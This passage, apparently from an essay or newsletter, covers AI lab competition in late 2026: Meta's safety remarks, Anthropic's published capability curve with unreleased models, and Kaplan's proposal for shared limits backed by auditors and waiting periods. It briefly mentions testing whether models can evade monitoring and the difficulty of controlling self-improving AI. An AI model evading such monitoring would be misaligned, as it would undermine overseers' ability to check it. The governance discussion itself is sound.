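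Meta's response was vaguer. Alexandr Wang, who leads its AI work, wrote at about the same time that people would struggle to control AI that improved itself without constraint, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*. He called for urgent progress on safety, which is a much weaker commitment than agreeing to a limit.

thezvi urged Anthropic and Google to publish their figures too. He thought Anthropic might have to wait until 14 December, because securities law restricts what a company can say just after it lists its shares. Anthropic published on 4 December. Its curve goes back to the first Claude model in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a much higher capability score than Fable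 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. Anthropic thereby confirmed part of what its employees had told Axios anonymously a week and a half earlier, that it had far better models in-house.

Kaplan proposed setting a common limit by combining capability scores, rather than loss, with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up research, and embedded outside auditors. Labs would also wait before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor, as Anthropic plans to do for 14 days. A lab could not avoid that wait by moving work from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

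OpenAI and Anthropic now know that each has an unreleased model from November that is better than anything it sells. They probably can't tell whose is better, because Anthropic presumably doesn't have OpenAI's test data. If the two companies are close, the race models have mixed implications for whether they should find out. An outside evaluator with access to both companies could run the same tests on both models and report only whether each was within an agreed limit, not how far apart they were.
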